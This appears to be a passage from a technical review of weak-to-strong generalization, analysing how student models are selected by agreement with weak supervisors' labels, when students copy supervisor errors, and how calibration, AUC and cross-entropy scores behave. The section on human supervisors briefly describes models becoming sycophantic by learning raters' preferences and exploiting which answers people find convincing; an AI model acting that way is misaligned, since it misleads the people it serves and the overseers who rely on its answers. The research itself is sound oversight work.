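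Charikar and colleagues expect misfit and gain to be related in classification too, but less cleanly. When the truth lies in a convex class and the error is squared, fitting the weak labels can only move the student from the supervisor's answer toward the truth. In classification, a disagreement helps if the student overrides a wrong label and hurts if it makes a needless mistake where the supervisor was right.

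### Choosing a supervisor

The choice becomes harder when the candidates also differ in their supervisors, because the size of a student's gain doesn't determine which student is best. Li and Cai make this precise for students that can represent any linear combination of fixed features. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that it filters out. Let $A$ be the true error of a student trained on ground truth. Then

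$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited error}$$

$$\text{gain} = \text{filtered error} - A$$

If $A$ is zero, the gain equals the misfit. A student can have a large gain simply because its supervisor made many errors that the student couldn't learn.

Suppose that $A$ is zero and that there are two supervisors. The first has an error of 21, made up of an inherited part of 10 and a filtered part of 11. The second has an inherited part of 0.1 and a filtered part of 1. The first supervisor's student improves on it by 11 and the second's by only 1, but the students' true errors are 10 and 0.1. Choosing the student with the larger misfit would therefore select the one whose error is 100 times as large. Charikar and colleagues ask how to find supervisors with which a strong model will have a large misfit. This example suggests that searching for large misfit alone could favour supervisors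 because they make additional errors.

Choosing the more accurate supervisor isn't always right either. Two supervisors with the same total error can produce students with very different errors, depending on how much of its supervisor's error each student can represent. In a simulated group of supervisors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student of 0.70 when errors had no particular structure, and 0.34 when they did.

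In their coin-flip example, described earlier, two situations that look identical without correct labels require opposite choices. Both students have a misfit of 1, but comparing each with its own supervisor gives very different gains:

| First situation | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |

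In the second situation, the rows are swapped. The two students therefore have equal misfits even though one has a loss of 1 and the other a gain of 3, and the student with the gain is the worse one. Charikar and colleagues' rule would choose correctly in both situations, but only because the supervisors' true errors would decide the choice.

In this version of the example, $A$ is 1, so the student's class doesn't contain the truth and the theorem doesn't apply. Li and Cai also give a version in which the theorem applies. The correct answer is then $\tfrac12u$ or $-\tfrac12u$, where $u$ is one of the features that the student can use, and everything else stays the same. The theorem holds exactly, and each student's error is lower than its own supervisor's by 1, the size of the student's misfit. The students' errors are 3.25 and 7.25 in one situation, and 7.25 and 3.25 in the other, so even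 a researcher who knew every gain for certain would have no basis for choosing between the students.

In the original version, a student trained on the average of the two supervisors' labels has an error of 2.25 in both situations, lower than that of either supervisor or either student. The best mixture would lower the error to 2, but its weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. Li and Cai prove that without correct labels, no method of choosing the weights can guarantee an expected error below 2.25 in both situations. Equal weights are therefore the safest choice in this example.

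All of Li and Cai's experiments are simulations, and their results assume that every student uses the same training settings, which don't depend on the labels. A researcher who selects by agreement would adjust the penalty or the stopping time separately for each supervisor. This breaks the assumption, so a mixture of labels no longer produces the corresponding mixture of students.

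## How learnable the supervisor's errors are

Which of the three views of the agreement criterion applies depends largely on how well the candidates can predict the supervisor's errors. Weak labels are a reliable validation set if no candidate can reproduce the errors on new questions. The criterion favours copying if candidates can learn to predict the errors. Disagreement is a sign of improvement if some candidates can represent the errors and better candidates can't.

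### When copying raises agreement

A student can rarely change its answer to one question alone, because it gives similar answers to questions that look similar to it. Take a group of yes-or-no questions that a student can't tell apart and currently answers correctly. Suppose that $k$ of them have wrong weak labels and $m$ have correct ones. If the student switches to the wrong answer on the whole group, it gains $k$ matches with the supervisor and loses $m$:

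$$\text{change in matches} = k - m \qquad \text{change in correct answers} = -(k+m)$$

Copying therefore raises agreement only if most of the labels in the group are wrong.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 300 of 1,000 validation questions. If its errors are random, about 30% of the labels in any large group of questions are wrong. A student that switches from the right answer to the wrong one on a group of 100 then gains about 30 matches and loses about 70, so selecting by agreement correctly favours a student that didn't switch. But if the student can pick out a group of 100 in which 60 labels are wrong, switching gains 60 matches and loses 40. Agreement rises by 2 percentage points, while accuracy falls by 10.

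Whether an error is learnable thus depends on the student as well as the supervisor. A student with a more detailed representation can separate the 60 wrongly labelled questions from the other 40, and can then copy the wrong labels without losing any matches.

### Experiments with artificial errors

Burns and colleagues tested how the type of supervisor error affects the student by constructing weak labels. In one experiment they ran SciQ, a dataset of science questions, through a medium-sized model and trained the supervisors and the student as linear classifiers on its internal features. Each supervisor used only the first $k$ features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

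| Weak labels | Can the student predict the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor with fewer features | Yes | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Correct labels, randomly flipped to the same accuracy | No | Student much more accurate than its labels |
| From a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Partly | Student about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor |

In the first case the student agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct, which is a sign of copying. In the last case the student removed the random errors and kept the predictable ones. Selecting by agreement would lead to the same outcome, because if fewer than half of the labels are flipped, the classifier with the highest expected agreement is an exact copy of the 300-feature supervisor.

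Burns and colleagues then added artificial errors to the language datasets by changing just enough correct labels to match a small model's accuracy. Depending on the version, they changed labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between versions, although the weak labels were equally accurate in all of them.

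Students trained by a real small model often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. This happened much sooner when the supervisor's errors were on the longest questions, which a student can easily recognise. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a remark to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct", and asking for the student's opinion. A student that repeated the remark would match every held-out weak label. The average PGR was 0.002 with ordinary training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with about 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

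Li and Cai give a similar example with supervisors that predict numbers. The supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the case where most of the supervisors' error lies in a direction the student can't represent, and 6 in the other.

### Students trained by small models

Real small-model supervisors fall between these extremes. As described earlier, students' agreement with their supervisors on language tasks was high, often above the supervisor's accuracy $p$. Burns and colleagues also found high agreement when they trained students on chess and reward modelling.

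A student that copies none of its supervisor's errors can agree with it on at most a share $p$ of questions, where $p$ is the supervisor's accuracy. If agreement is higher than $p$, the difference is the minimum share of questions on which the student copies an error. For example, if a supervisor is 70% accurate and its student agrees with it on 80% of questions, the student repeats its errors on at least 10% of all questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

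Apart from sampling error, coincidence can't explain agreement above the supervisor's accuracy $p$. On yes-or-no tasks, if the supervisor is better than chance and the student's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, their expected agreement is at most $p$, and it reaches $p$ only if the student makes no mistakes. But agreement above $p$ doesn't show that the student learned the supervisor's errors from the weak labels, since the same questions may have been difficult for both models from the start.

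On the language tasks, larger students also agreed less with the supervisor when Burns and colleagues measured agreement by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. They found similar trends in reward modelling. Agreement also fell with student size in chess, but they report only overall agreement there, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from copying fewer errors.

They call the trend surprising, because larger students are trained to imitate the supervisor and have more capacity to do so. They also point to earlier work on knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions. In that work, students often failed to match their teachers closely even when they had enough capacity.

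Lower agreement didn't always mean a better student. In chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors but recovered a smaller fraction of the performance gap (PGR). Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. A student can agree less without improving, because it can replace its supervisor's wrong move with a different wrong one. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap.

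Burns and colleagues made the weak labels harder to imitate by adding random noise to them. Students then reproduced the original labels less well, especially early in training, but this alone did not make them more accurate.

### Errors that are costly to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making other mistakes. In their setup, every example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student is stable on an example if it gives the same answer to all of that example's neighbours.

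Take one class, such as reviews that are in fact positive. Let $G$ be the examples that the supervisor labels correctly and $B$ those that it labels wrongly. For a group $U$ of examples from $G$, let $N(U)$ be all the neighbours of the group. The data satisfy the expansion condition with constants $c$ and $q$ if

$$P(N(U) \mid B) > c \cdot P(U \mid G)$$

for every group $U$ that contains more than a share $q$ of $G$ and consists of examples that some possible student answers correctly and stably. In words, any large group of correctly labelled examples must have enough neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones.

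This limits how many errors a stable student can copy. If it correctly answers a share $s$ of the correctly labelled examples, where $s$ is greater than $q$, then more than a share $cs$ of the wrongly labelled examples are neighbours of the ones it answers correctly. A stable student must answer these neighbours correctly too, so the share $r$ of errors that it overrides is greater than $cs$. If $c$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.95, the student overrides more than 76% of the supervisor's errors in that class. It can copy more of them only by getting more of the correctly labelled examples wrong or by becoming less stable.

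Lang and colleagues turn this into a limit on the student's true error. Let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate in the class, $m$ the share of weak labels that the student contradicts, and $u$ the share of examples on which it is unstable. If $m$ and $u$ aren't too large, the student's true error is at most

$$m + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac32 c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u$$

For candidates with the same $u$, closer agreement gives a lower limit, which supports the agreement criterion. But if a student copies the supervisor by becoming unstable, the last term increases. With a supervisor that is wrong 30% of the time, each point of instability raises the limit by 1.5 points, so a student that gains 2 points of agreement but loses 2 points of stability ends up with a higher limit.

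Researchers can estimate a student's instability without correct labels by comparing its answers to an example and its paraphrases. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the student that contradicts the fewest weak labels while staying as stable as possible. They offer this as a framework for future methods and do not test it as a way to choose among trained students.

They did check the expansion condition on film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label in other cases. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model, and the neighbours were paraphrases generated by language models. The table covers the reviews that the rule labelled, with the student's worst results from five runs:

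| True class | Supervisor's error | Measured $c$ | Weak labels contradicted | Upper limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The limits come from a tighter version of the formula. They correctly indicated that the student would improve on the rule for negative reviews, but did not guarantee this for positive ones, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. By the identity for yes-or-no tasks, the student overrode roughly 86% of the wrong labels on negative reviews and 41% on positive ones. These shares are approximate because the worst results may come from different runs.

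A student given only word counts can reproduce the same rule exactly by relying on the two words and ignoring the rest. It would then agree perfectly with its supervisor but not improve on it. It would also be unstable, since a paraphrase that replaces "horrible" with "dreadful" could change its answer.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the check has limits. Finding the group of examples with the fewest neighbours is computationally infeasible, so they used an approximate, randomised search, which can overestimate $c$. Their experiments cover a narrow range of tasks. The check also can't be run without correct labels, because it requires knowing which weak labels are wrong.

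Another approach is to remove errors before the student can learn them. *Trust Functions* (2026) starts from the same premise, that errors in weak labels spread to the student unless the structure of the data lets it correct them. Its method learns when to trust the supervisor and trains the student only on the trusted labels. On multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, these students performed about as well as students trained on ground truth. This suggests that the remaining errors did little harm, but because the filter determines which of the supervisor's errors reach the student, the results provide little evidence of how well students resist errors in unfiltered labels.

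### Similarity between supervisor and student

How much a student gains may also depend on whether it makes the same mistakes as its supervisor before training. Goel and colleagues measured this with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which extends the error consistency measure described earlier. Unlike error consistency, CAPA does not treat two different wrong answers as agreement, and it accounts for how confident the models are.

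For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement $O$ is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each answered at random according to its own stated probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If each question has $K$ options, two models with unrelated errors have an expected agreement of

$$E = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

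$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{O - E}{1 - E}$$

Like error consistency, CAPA is 0 for unrelated errors, and computing it requires at least an estimate of how often each model is right.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, using the confidence loss. Before each run, they used CAPA to measure the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student. The correlation between this similarity and the student's gain from training was −0.85, so students tended to gain more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's.

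Much of this relationship reflects differences in accuracy. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the student, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. They note that their results are correlational, because showing a causal effect would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

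Averaged over the 180 runs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on ground truth | 86.3% |

The supervisor got some questions wrong that the student trained on ground truth got right. On these questions, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied a little over a quarter of the errors it was capable of correcting.

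Agreeing with the supervisor can also help, since the supervisor may know things the student doesn't. On questions where the supervisor was right and the student trained on ground truth was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. That is plausible, but the figure alone is weak evidence, because guessing on a yes-or-no question would succeed about half the time.

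They also tested whether models make more similar errors as they become more capable. They took 130 language models from a public leaderboard, sorted them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

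This is consistent with the finding that larger students agree less with their supervisors. In the leaderboard comparison both models become more capable, whereas Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and made only the student larger. A weak model's errors may therefore be hard for a much stronger student to copy, while two models of similar ability share many errors even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. If developers use increasingly capable AI systems to supervise only slightly stronger students, the leaderboard comparison may be more relevant.

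### Errors that people make

Burns and colleagues warn that human supervisors may be easier to copy than small models, because language models learn from human writing what people tend to believe and what misleads them. They are much less likely to learn where a particular small model makes mistakes.

A model that can predict which answers people find convincing can identify the questions on which most human labels are wrong. It can then copy those labels with little loss of agreement on other questions. Models that know more about people would also be better at copying, which could reverse the trend in which larger students copied less.

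Human errors are also often systematic. For example, human raters reward answers that tell people what they want to hear, which is partly why AI models become sycophantic. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that models readily learn such errors because a simple habit can reduce training loss considerably. It proposes giving the model a description of its evaluator during training, then replacing this with a description of an ideal evaluator when people use the model. This is meant to make the model associate the errors with the flawed evaluator, so that it no longer makes them in use.

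Experiments with human supervisors are still scarce. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used both small models and people working under time limits as supervisors. They expect both kinds of supervisor to make systematic errors, for example from faulty reasoning or social biases. Students supervised by small models wrote better answers than their supervisors in mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, but they also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes and did much worse than students trained on correct answers.

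Ye and colleagues then tried to remove the copied errors. They showed a supervisor the original training answers next to answers written by the student, replaced the original when the supervisor preferred the student's, and retrained the student on the revised data. This improved the students with both small-model and human supervisors. The improvement with human supervisors suggests that the student, Llama 3 70B, hadn't simply learned to reproduce the workers' errors. If it had, replacing their answers with its own would have brought little benefit.

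This is encouraging, but it measures answer quality and doesn't directly measure how many human errors the student copied. Time pressure may also produce careless mistakes that vary between workers, which a student can't predict and tends to average out. Errors that most people make even with plenty of time would be more dangerous, and a time limit may not reproduce them.

In the same experiments, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between pairs of answers and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. When the comparisons were accurate, a weak penalty worked best because it let the student make the large changes needed to correct its copied errors. When the comparisons came from a small model, a weak penalty made the student worse. Only a fairly strong penalty helped, but it also kept most of the copied errors in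 place. The best strength therefore depended on how reliable the supervisor was, which can make it difficult to choose, because someone with only weak labels would have to estimate that reliability.

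## What the supervisor's confidence adds to the score

A supervisor that gives probabilities also estimates how reliable each of its labels is. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained their students on these probabilities but decided when to stop training using only how often the student's answers matched the supervisor's. Under that rule, overriding a label that the supervisor gave with 51% confidence lowers the score as much as overriding one it gave with 99%. Including the probabilities in the selection score would reduce the penalty for overriding a doubtful label, but it would still penalize the student when the override is correct.

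### Cross-entropy

Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" for a question and $s$ the student's. The cross-entropy between them is

$$-w\ln s - (1-w)\ln(1-s) = H(w) + \text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the supervisor, and the second is zero only when $s = w$, so held-out cross-entropy favours an exact copy, just as the training loss does.

This follows from a property that usually makes cross-entropy a good way to compare models. As Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) explain in *Beyond calibration*, cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model minimises its expected loss only by giving the true probabilities of the labels, which here are the supervisor's.

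Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and "yes" is correct. Measured against the supervisor's probabilities, a student that gives "yes" 0.99 has a loss of 1.85 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and a student that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.67. The first student has the higher loss, even though it agrees with the supervisor and is right, because it is more confident than the supervisor.

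If the student also disagrees, it pays more. Let $q$ be the supervisor's confidence in its answer, and $c$ the student's confidence in its own. Compared with agreeing at the same confidence, disagreeing adds

$$(2q-1)\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

When a student is 90% confident, disagreeing with the supervisor instead of agreeing adds 0.44 nats to the cross-entropy if the supervisor's confidence is 0.6, and 1.76 nats if it is 0.9. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a student less for overriding doubtful labels. But the penalty also grows with the student's own confidence, so it is largest for the corrections the student is surest about.

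A theoretical result points the same way. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure each model's true error by its KL divergence from the correct probabilities. They prove that the student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most

$$C\sqrt{\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)}$$

where $C$ is a constant and the divergence is an average over questions. Selecting for low cross-entropy makes this limit smaller. The limit says nothing about whether a student with a larger divergence has actually improved, since a larger divergence also allows its error to be higher than the supervisor's.

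### ROC AUC

ROC AUC, which EleutherAI used to decide when to stop training, is the probability that a student scores a random "yes" item above a random "no" item, with ties counting as half. A student that gives 0.95 to every "yes" item and 0.55 to every "no" item has a perfect AUC, even though it answers "yes" to everything at the usual threshold of 0.5. The student from the previous example does not lose AUC merely for being surer than its supervisor.

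AUC compares two groups of items, so the researcher has to round the weak labels to "yes" or "no", which discards the supervisor's confidence. The student's score still falls when it overrides the supervisor. If the supervisor wrongly marks an item "no" and the student ranks it at the top, nearly all of the item's comparisons with "yes" items count against the student. If the student is unsure and ranks it in the middle, only about half do.

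AUC is a safe way to rank candidates if the wrong labels are random within each class. In that case, a formula in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives

$$\text{AUC on weak labels} = (\pi-\pi')\,\text{true AUC} + \frac{1-\pi+\pi'}{2}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items marked "yes" that are truly "yes", and $\pi'$ is the same share among items marked "no". With $\pi = 0.7$ and $\pi' = 0.3$, a true AUC of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a perfect one becomes 0.70, so the order survives.

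*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the guarantee to some errors that vary between items, provided the errors preserve the order of the items' true probabilities of "yes". A supervisor with fixed answers breaks this condition whenever it marks one true "yes" as "no" and another item's true "no" as "yes". A perfect student then gets no credit for ranking those two items correctly, while a copy of the supervisor gets credit for ranking them the wrong way round.

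### A score based on calibration

A supervisor is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 60% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.6 are right. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated. This suggests a score that estimates the student's accuracy directly.

On a yes-or-no item, the supervisor has confidence $q$ in its label. If the student agrees with that label, the researcher estimates the student's chance of being right as $q$ and adds $q$ to its score. If the student disagrees, it is right only when the supervisor is wrong, so the researcher adds $1-q$. The calibrated score is the average of these values over all items.

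Consider 1,000 validation items and a calibrated supervisor that has confidence 0.6 on half of them and 0.9 on the other half. Students X and Y differ only in how many of the low-confidence errors they override:

| Supervisor's confidence | Weak label | Items | X is right on | Y is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Correct | 300 | 270 | 270 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 200 | 150 | 40 |
| 0.9 | Correct | 450 | 440 | 440 |
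| 0.9 | Wrong | 50 | 10 | 10 |

At low confidence, X agrees with the supervisor on 320 items and disagrees on 180, which adds $0.6 \times 320 + 0.4 \times 180 = 264$. At high confidence, it agrees on 480 and disagrees on 20, which adds 434. X's calibrated score is therefore 69.8%.

The next table compares all four scores and includes a student with no errors and an exact copy of the supervisor. We assume that every student except the copy always answers with 90% confidence, and that each student agrees equally often with the supervisor's "yes" and "no" labels.

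| Student | Accuracy | Agreement | AUC | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 75% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 67.0% |
| X | 87% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 69.8% |
| Y | 76% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.72 | 72.0% |
| Copy of the supervisor | 75% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75.0% |

The calibrated score reduces Y's lead over X from 11 points to 2.2, but Y still scores higher. All four scores rank the students in exactly the wrong order.

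Cross-entropy on the weak labels also penalises the perfect student for becoming more confident. Raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce its loss on the correct labels from 0.105 to 0.010 but increase its loss on the weak labels from 0.83 to 1.53.

### Why calibration can't reverse the order

Among the items with confidence $q$, let $a$ be the share on which the student agrees with the supervisor. The student's calibrated score on these items is

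$$qa + (1-q)(1-a) = (1-q) + (2q-1)a$$

For any $q$ above one half, the score rises with $a$. Each disagreement lowers the summed score by $2q-1$, whether the model is correcting the supervisor or making a new mistake. X disagrees with the supervisor on 110 more items than Y, all at confidence 0.6, and each lowers the sum by 0.2, which gives the gap of 2.2 points.

The score is highest when the student always agrees with the supervisor, and then it equals the supervisor's average confidence. If the supervisor is calibrated, this is also the supervisor's accuracy. A student's calibrated score can therefore never exceed its supervisor's accuracy, even though the selection is meant to find a student more accurate than its supervisor.

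The estimate goes wrong because it treats all items with the same confidence as equally likely to have a wrong label. For each item, let $R$ be 1 if the supervisor is right and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the student agrees with it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{calibrated score} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(R, A \mid q)\right]$$

The covariance is positive when, among labels the supervisor gave with the same confidence, the student tends to agree with the correct ones and disagree with the wrong ones. The score underestimates X by 17.2 points and Y by only 4.0, because X separates correct from wrong doubtful labels much better. If the covariance is zero at every confidence level, the score is exact, but the student can't beat its supervisor.

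To illustrate the underlying problem, Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns everyone in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer. Although 60% of the group has cancer, everyone in one half could have it and only 20% in the other. They call the resulting error, which calibration doesn't measure, the grouping loss. With squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among items that receive the same score.

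Suppose that, of the 500 low-confidence items, the supervisor is right on all 250 of one kind and on 50 of the 250 of another. That makes 300 in total, as its confidence of 0.6 implies. A student that can tell the two kinds apart and reverses every label of the second kind gets 450 items right, but its calibrated score is 50%, compared with 60% for a student that copies every label.

In this example the supervisor's expected squared error is 0.24, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. The other 0.08 would remain even if the supervisor could identify each item's kind. If a student can recognise every wrong label, the whole 0.24 is grouping loss. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) illustrates the difference with a calibrated predictor that gives heads a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, or the predictor may be unable to distinguish two coins with opposite biases. On questions with definite answers,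 a supervisor's doubt is like the second case, and a stronger student may be able to resolve it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by splitting items with similar confidence into regions and comparing how often the answer is "yes" in each. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the same method to study language models' confidence in their answers. But the method requires correct labels, so someone without them can't use it to fix the calibrated score.

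As with plain agreement, the error doesn't cancel when a researcher compares two students, because the score underestimates X by about four times as much as it does Y. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that judge other models' answers. Correcting a judge's errors with a human-labelled sample may not work equally well for both models being compared.

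### What the calibrated score does improve

Weighting by confidence can still correct some rankings. Suppose one student corrects 60 errors that the supervisor made with confidence 0.6. Another copies those errors and also gets 20 items wrong that the supervisor labelled correctly with confidence 0.9. The two students otherwise give the same answers, so the first is right on 80 more items. The agreement criterion rejects it because it disagrees with the supervisor on 40 more items. Under the calibrated score, the first student loses $60 \times 0.2 = 12$ for its corrections and the second loses $20 \times 0.8 = 16$ for its mistakes, so the researcher chooses the first.

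The calibrated score also needs fewer items than agreement in the harmless case, where the student's errors are unrelated to the supervisor's at each level of confidence. Low-confidence labels then carry little information about which student is better, so giving them less weight reduces random variation. With the same supervisor, and two students whose gap in accuracy is the same on both halves of the data, comparing the students by agreement takes about 4 times as many items as comparing them with correct labels, while the calibrated score takes about 2.9 times as many.

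### Scoring only the confident items

A simpler option is to drop the items on which the supervisor is unsure. In the example, only 50 of the 500 items with confidence 0.9 have wrong labels, so a student gains much less by copying errors. In the harmless case, this works almost as well as the calibrated score. It requires about 3.1 times as many items as correct labels would, counting the dropped ones.

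The researcher then has no evidence about the students' answers to harder questions. X and Y both have 96% agreement and 90% accuracy on the confident items, so they tie even though their overall accuracy differs by 11 points. The score no longer favours Y, but the researcher has to choose between the two at random.

Burns and colleagues tested a similar filter on training data, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned, and they did not test the filter as a way of choosing students. Still, they fit the idea that beyond a certain point, cleaner labels don't make up for the loss of difficult examples.

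In another experiment, they trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated easy based on how well people do on them. These models beat the untrained model on the whole test set, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better and sometimes slightly worse. A researcher who validated them only on easy puzzles would have missed this.

Shi and colleagues brought the discarded hard questions back in a second stage of training. The student answered them after its first round of training, and the researchers kept the answers it gave consistently. Doing this in a validation set would create a different bias, because the student's own answers would become the labels and favour candidates that resemble it.

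Errors that survive a confidence filter may also be the ones other models are most likely to share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied a setup in which a first judge marks every answer and passes the ones it is unsure about to a second. On six of seven sets of graded answers, the first judge's confidence gave some indication of whether it was right, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. On the seventh it gave none. The second judge repeated the first judge's errors most often where the first judge was most confident, repeating 80.5% to 92.8% of them in that range.

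Neither judge trained the other, so this is indirect evidence about students and supervisors. If students behave similarly, keeping only the labels the supervisor is confident in will leave fewer wrong labels in the validation set, but students will be more likely to copy each one that remains. The filter would then remove less of the bias than the drop in wrong labels suggests.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses a different signal, an estimate of whether the strong model knows the answer. A classifier trained on a separate set of science questions produces the estimate, which determines when the student trains on weak labels. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this method improved on the confidence loss, raising PGR from 0.61 to 0.65 on SciQ, from −0.11 to 0.15 on BoolQ and from 0.27 to 0.35 on CosmosQA. A similar estimate might help a researcher choosing a student judge which disagreements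 to trust, because the supervisor's confidence can't measure what the student knows. But the paper used the estimate for training, so these gains don't show how well it would work for selection.

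## How much accuracy the criterion has cost in experiments

The accuracy lost by choosing the checkpoint that agrees most often with held-out weak labels is the gap between its ground-truth accuracy and that of the most accurate checkpoint in the same run. Burns and colleagues measured this gap most directly, on their language tasks.

### Stopping points in weak-to-strong training

They tracked each student's accuracy on ground truth throughout training, then compared PGR at the end of training, at the checkpoint that agreed best with held-out weak labels, and at the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy. They call stopping at the most accurate checkpoint "cheating" because it requires ground-truth labels. They report the median PGR for each of the three over all tasks and supervisor-student pairs.

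Stopping on ground truth gave about 15 percentage points more PGR than training to the end, and about 10 points more than stopping on weak labels. So stopping on weak labels gave about 5 points more than training to the end, roughly a third of the gain from a perfect choice of stopping point. If the supervisor is 70% accurate and the strong ceiling is 90%, the 10-point difference in PGR between the two stopping rules equals 2 points of accuracy.

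The shortfall was larger where the student was much more capable than its supervisor. It also depended on the training method:

| Students | Training | Stopping point | PGR lost compared with the most accurate checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, all pairs | Ordinary | End of training | About 15 points |
| Language tasks, all pairs | Ordinary | Best match with weak labels | About 10 points |
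| Language tasks, large capability gap | Ordinary | Best match with weak labels | About 15 points |
| Language tasks, large capability gap | Confidence loss | Best match with weak labels | About 5 points |
| Reward modelling | Ordinary | End of training | About 5 points |

A student trained with the confidence loss copies fewer errors as training goes on, so a badly chosen stopping point does less damage.

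In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues did no early stopping on weak labels, so the 5 points measure the accuracy lost by training to the end, not by using the criterion. The loss is sizeable for this task, where ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. It remained when Burns and colleagues improved the method by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, and stopping on ground truth raised it further, to about 0.3 to 0.4.

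### How far to trust these figures

The checkpoint with the highest measured accuracy looks better than it is, because noise in the evaluation can raise a checkpoint's score above the others, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a run saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and any two of them give different answers on 5% of 1,000 test items. If those differences are random, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.9 points too high on average. With a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, this adds nearly 5 points to PGR.

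This luck inflates the 15-point and 10-point figures by the same amount, because both are measured from the most accurate checkpoint. It doesn't affect the 5-point gap between the final checkpoint and the one chosen on weak labels. If the true figures were 10 and 5, the criterion would have achieved half of the available gain instead of a third. A researcher can avoid the problem by finding the best checkpoint on one half of the test set and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

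The median for the most accurate checkpoints and the median for those chosen on weak labels may come from different pairs of models, so the difference between them isn't necessarily the loss for a typical pair. A median also gives little information about the worst cases, which matter a lot to someone who will train only one student.

The main limitation of these figures is that they cover only when to stop training, and not the choice of learning rate, loss function or model size, where agreement could do more harm. For example, choosing the weight on the confidence loss by agreement could lower PGR by more than 50 points in the most extreme pairing, several times the drop from stopping at the wrong time. This is an inference from the agreement figures, because Burns and colleagues never chose the weight that way.

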